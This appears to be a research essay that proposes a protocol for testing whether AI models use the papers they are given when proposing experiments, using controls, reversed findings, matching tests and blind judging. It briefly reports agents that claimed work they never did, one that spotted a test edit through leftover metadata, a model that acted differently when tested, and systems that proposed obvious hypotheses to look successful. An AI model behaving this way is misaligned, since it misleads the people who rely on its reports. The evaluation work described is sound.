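The following protocol is a synthesis. None of the studies above follows all of it, but researchers have used most of its parts separately.

1. Choose recent papers that leave a real conflict or question unresolved.
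2. Check what the model already knows about them.
3. Ask for proposals with the right papers, with no papers, and with other papers on the same topic.
4. Reverse one reported finding and see whether the proposals change appropriately.
5. Identify the obvious follow-ups and count them separately.
6. Have experts judge the proposals blind.
7. Run a random sample of proposals as well as the experts' favourites.

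### Choosing papers and checking memory

Lit2Test chose its papers for an open question, but the two results in its example of a disagreement were compatible. It would be safer to have two experts read the full papers and independently write down the conflict. Kanke also left out papers that needed large training runs or models with more than 8 billion parameters, which helps keep follow-ups affordable.

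Some sets should contain no conflict, as a control. In *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), agents measured a material's thermal properties with a simulator that might be missing some of the physics. In about 30% of the tasks nothing was wrong, which would expose an agent that distrusted every simulator.

Using recent papers in the test reduces the risk of memorisation, and some further precautions take little effort. In *Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues replaced reference details with anonymous labels and left out anything published on or after the target paper's date. These steps keep clues out of the prompt, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

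The critic of the masked-paper study suggested asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper. This check needs a positive control, an older paper that the model probably knows. If the check can't detect memory of an older, well-known paper, finding no memory of the new ones is weak evidence that the model doesn't know them. The critic reports that Claude Fable could recall a small detail of one such older paper, about a model that added type hints to its code only when it was being tested.

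### Right papers, no papers and other papers

Wang and colleagues compared ideas generated from the topic alone with ideas generated from different sets of papers, and measured how varied the ideas were. To test whether a proposal is grounded in the papers, researchers can instead count how often a particular experiment appears in each condition. The table gives invented counts of the contract experiment among 20 proposals per condition.

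| Right papers | No papers | Other papers on the topic | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2 | The experiment depends on these papers |
| 12 | 11 | 12 | The model can produce it from the topic or from memory |
| 12 | 1 | 11 | Reading about the topic helps, but these particular papers aren't needed |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The model rarely designs this experiment, so the counts can't show whether it used the papers |

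The other papers should match the right ones in number, length and date. The order of the papers should vary, because the first tends to have the most influence. Web search has to be off, or the model could find the missing papers.

The wording of the request also has to stay the same across conditions, because it can strongly affect what a model proposes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes 13 trial runs of an agent that chooses its own questions. When the instructions set the field to computer science, 7 of the 15 candidate questions in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, which resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the run. For the next run, Fujimura removed the field and suggested societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about those. Other parts of the instructions changed too, so this wasn't a controlled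 comparison, but a change of wording between conditions could easily hide the effect of the papers.

### Reversing a finding

Suppose an edited version of paper B reports that reasoning first raised accuracy on contracts from 66% to 74%. Papers A and B now agree, so there is no loss to explain. A sensible proposal might instead be to test why accuracy improves on long documents even though paper C finds more misquotations in them. If the model still proposes shortening the contracts to find the cause of the loss, it is not using paper B's result.

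*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) made three kinds of edit to biological data. The same kinds of edit would work for papers.

| Edit | Example in paper B | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Reword the text and reorder the tables | Proposals vary no more than they do between two runs with the original paper |
| Withdrawn | Delete the accuracy results | The contract experiment disappears, or the model points out that the results are missing |
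| Reversed | Report a gain instead of a loss | The proposal takes the gain into account |

In Zhang and Li's study, agents answered 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Claude agents got 95% right with the data and 83% right without it. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was withdrawn and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that measure, the agents scored 41%.

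In one run, the gene PECAM1 was deleted from the data, and the agent was asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still gave it as the answer, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

The same rule could apply to proposals. Suppose a model designs a good experiment for 24 of 40 literature sets. For 16 of those 24, its proposal changes when the key finding is removed, and for 10 of those 16, it also changes appropriately when the finding is reversed. The model's score is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although 60% of its original proposals were good. A model rarely writes the same proposal twice, so each version of the papers needs several runs.

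A convincing edit to a paper has to appear in the abstract, the tables and the discussion, and wherever another paper in the set cites the result. Zhang and Li found that one agent had detected a swap from a file name left in the data's metadata. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, a 2025 study of edited papers, used GPT-4o-mini to write the altered versions in several steps, including a round of self-revision. People should still check that each edit is plausible and changes nothing else.

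A model may fail to follow a reversed finding because it relies on what it learned in training. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. In the invented papers, researchers could replace "reasoning first" with "procedure K" throughout. If the model took account of the reversed result only under that name, its failure under the usual name was probably due to what it had learned about reasoning first in training.

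Following the evidence is sometimes poor judgement. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models made-up medical evidence in which the treatment was a toaster. After about six mentions, a model's internal representation of "toaster" resembled that of a real treatment. Test designers should therefore make reversed findings believable and give credit to a model that proposes replicating a surprising result before building on it.

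Researchers should also score all of a system's proposals, not just those that survive testing. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) reversed five well-known ecological patterns in a dataset, for instance by moving 70% of the fungus sightings to spring. Its system still proposed many hypotheses based on the model's background knowledge, and statistical tests rejected most of its proposals. The remaining discoveries followed the altered data, so scoring only those would have hidden how often the system ignored the data when proposing hypotheses.

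### Matching proposals to their papers

A matching test checks whether a proposal shows any sign of the literature the model received. A grader reads the proposal and five literature sets on the same topic, then picks the set they think the model was given. A grader who guessed at random would be right 20% of the time.

Suppose the grader is right about 18 of 50 proposals, or 36%. Guessing would give 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 2.8. The probability of getting at least 18 right by guessing is

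P(X ≥ 18) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.006

where the sum runs from k = 18 to 50. That is about 1 in 160, so the result is good evidence that the proposals contain some information about their source. The 95% confidence interval for the grader's accuracy runs from about 24% to 50%.

The effect may still be small. A grader who recognised 10 proposals with certainty and guessed the other 40 would get 10 + 40 × 0.2 = 18 right on average, so the result could come from a model that leaves a recognisable trace of the literature in only a fifth of its proposals.

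The calculation also assumes that the 50 proposals are independent. If they all came from the same five sets, ten from each, a single distinctive set could supply 10 correct matches, and guessing would supply the other 8. It's better to use 50 separate groups of five sets, with one proposal from each group.

A model could pass this test by copying vocabulary from the papers. A grader could easily match the proposal "Study misquotation in medicine leaflets and contracts" to the three invented papers, even if the model didn't use their findings. To check for this, a simple program can match proposals to sets by counting shared words. If the program also gets 18 right, the grader's score is no evidence that the model used the findings.

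A stronger safeguard is to build all five sets from the same papers but change the results. Reasoning first might hurt performance on contracts in one version, hurt it on leaflets in another, and make no difference to either in a third. The versions share nearly all their vocabulary, so the grader can beat chance only if the proposals depend on the results.

A low score doesn't prove that the model didn't use its papers, because several sets of papers on one topic may report the same finding. In the closest published test, Wang and colleagues had annotators rank eight papers by their connection to an idea. All eight had been in the model's prompt, so the annotators weren't comparing papers the model had been given with papers it hadn't.

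### Screening, judging and running the proposals

Researchers can find the obvious follow-ups with Kanke's method, which asks several models to list experiments from the paper alone. A second list, written from the topic alone, would catch generic proposals. Fujimura's agent uses a simpler screen. It writes down the first three questions it generates and can score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness, but this relies on the agent to judge its own ideas.

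Experts should judge the proposals without knowing who wrote them, which papers the model received or whether anyone had edited those papers. They also need to see the same version of the papers as the model, or a sensible response to a reversed finding will look like a mistake.

Raters may still disagree about broad qualities. When three doctoral students rated 20 ideas for Wang and colleagues, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.501 for quality and only 0.143 for novelty relative to the wider literature. Raters might agree more on narrower questions, such as whether a proposal misstates a finding or whether its possible results would support different conclusions.

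A random sample shows whether the experts chose well. Suppose they choose 10 of 100 proposals, and a program draws 20 at random from the other 90. If 6 of the experts' choices and 9 of the random sample give a clear answer, the success rates are 60% and 45%. The estimated number of successes among all 100 proposals is 6 + 0.45 × 90 = 46.5, or about 47%. With samples this small, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

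### When scientists supply the question

Two recent studies used unpublished research questions, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. In both, scientists chose the questions and the agent had to answer them.

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. One proposal was to find how much hardware noise a quantum method could tolerate before its output failed. The scientists also set the conditions for success. A model turned these into detailed checklists, to which the scientists made 112 edits.

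Nine agents each wrote one follow-up paper for each of the 15 directions, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Of these, 114 failed the honesty checks, mostly because the paper didn't match its code, its numbers contradicted the records, or it reported work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing these checks.

The overall score is zero partly because the grading is strict. One missed item fails a submission, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. But 83 also missed a scientific target. GPT-6 Astra was the only grader, so the agent with the best results also scored itself. No person attempted the same follow-ups, so it's unclear how many a scientist would complete to this standard.

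*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses a method called *shadow evaluation*, in which researchers with an unpublished paper give an agent its central question, then grade the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in model credits for each of two questions. The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

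The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong later, when they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In one run, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than four days left. A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and already had their own answers in mind, which could have made them harsher, but AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

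If each agent had to choose its own question, it might choose an easy one. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* notes that a system can raise its share of confirmed hypotheses by proposing obvious ones. The test would therefore need to score the question's value separately. Experts would also have to set the conditions for success after the agent had committed to a question and before it saw any results, because those conditions depend on the question.

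A poor paper would also be harder to explain, because the cause could be either the question or the way the agent investigated it. Having the same agent investigate a scientist's question as well would help to separate the two causes.

A test of literature use still needs to let the agent choose its own question, because an agent can answer a scientist's question well without relating any findings to each other. Fujimura's system shows that such a test is practical. In five consecutive runs, all reported, the agent went from a broad area to a finished paper, and AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near conference workshop standard.

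### Cost, human baselines and whole sets of proposals

Computing can be cheap if the experiments are small. A test with twenty literature sets and five proposals per set in each of four conditions (right papers, no papers, other papers and a reversed finding) would need 400 proposals. At *rTaste*'s average of about $15 for five proposals, a single agent could produce all 400 for about $1,200. With that study's limit of 45 minutes per experiment, running them would take at most 300 hours on one GPU. If three experts each spent ten minutes on every proposal, judging would take 200 hours and probably cost several times as much as the computing. For longer projects, computing costs more than judging. Lee and colleagues' agents ran for 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours per submission, and six of the 15 papers needed a machine with eight high-end GPUs.

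Weston and colleagues avoided most of the work of judging agents' answers by simulating the "real" material. They knew its true properties, so a formula could score the answers. A literature test could do the same with invented papers that report experiments on a simulated system. The test's designers would know which explanation of a conflict between papers was correct, and agents could not have memorised the answers, but the papers would be simpler than real ones.

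Unlike the researchers in Anthropic's study, human researchers should receive the same papers, time and number of attempts as the model. They should also write some proposals without the papers, since experts, like the model, already know about the topic. The researchers' proposals would also help to interpret the matching test. If a grader matched 36% of the model's proposals to the right papers, the effect would be weak compared with 80% for the researchers' proposals, but fairly strong compared with 40%.

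Scoring proposals one at a time can hide repetition. Suppose one model writes 20 proposals and 12 are good, but all 12 are versions of the contract experiment. Another model also writes 20, and only six are good, but those six test five different explanations. The first model has a higher success rate (60% versus 30%), but a laboratory would learn more from the second. In Wang and colleagues' study, reasoning similarly raised the average quality of ideas but slightly lowered their overall diversity, from 0.424 to 0.413.

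A fair score for a set of proposals is the number of distinct useful experiments in a fixed number of proposals. The share of proposals that are useful should appear next to it, because someone has to read the rest. The number can rise while the share falls. As the system in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* kept proposing hypotheses, it found more of the patterns known from published research, but a smaller share of its hypotheses held up once it had run out of easy ones.
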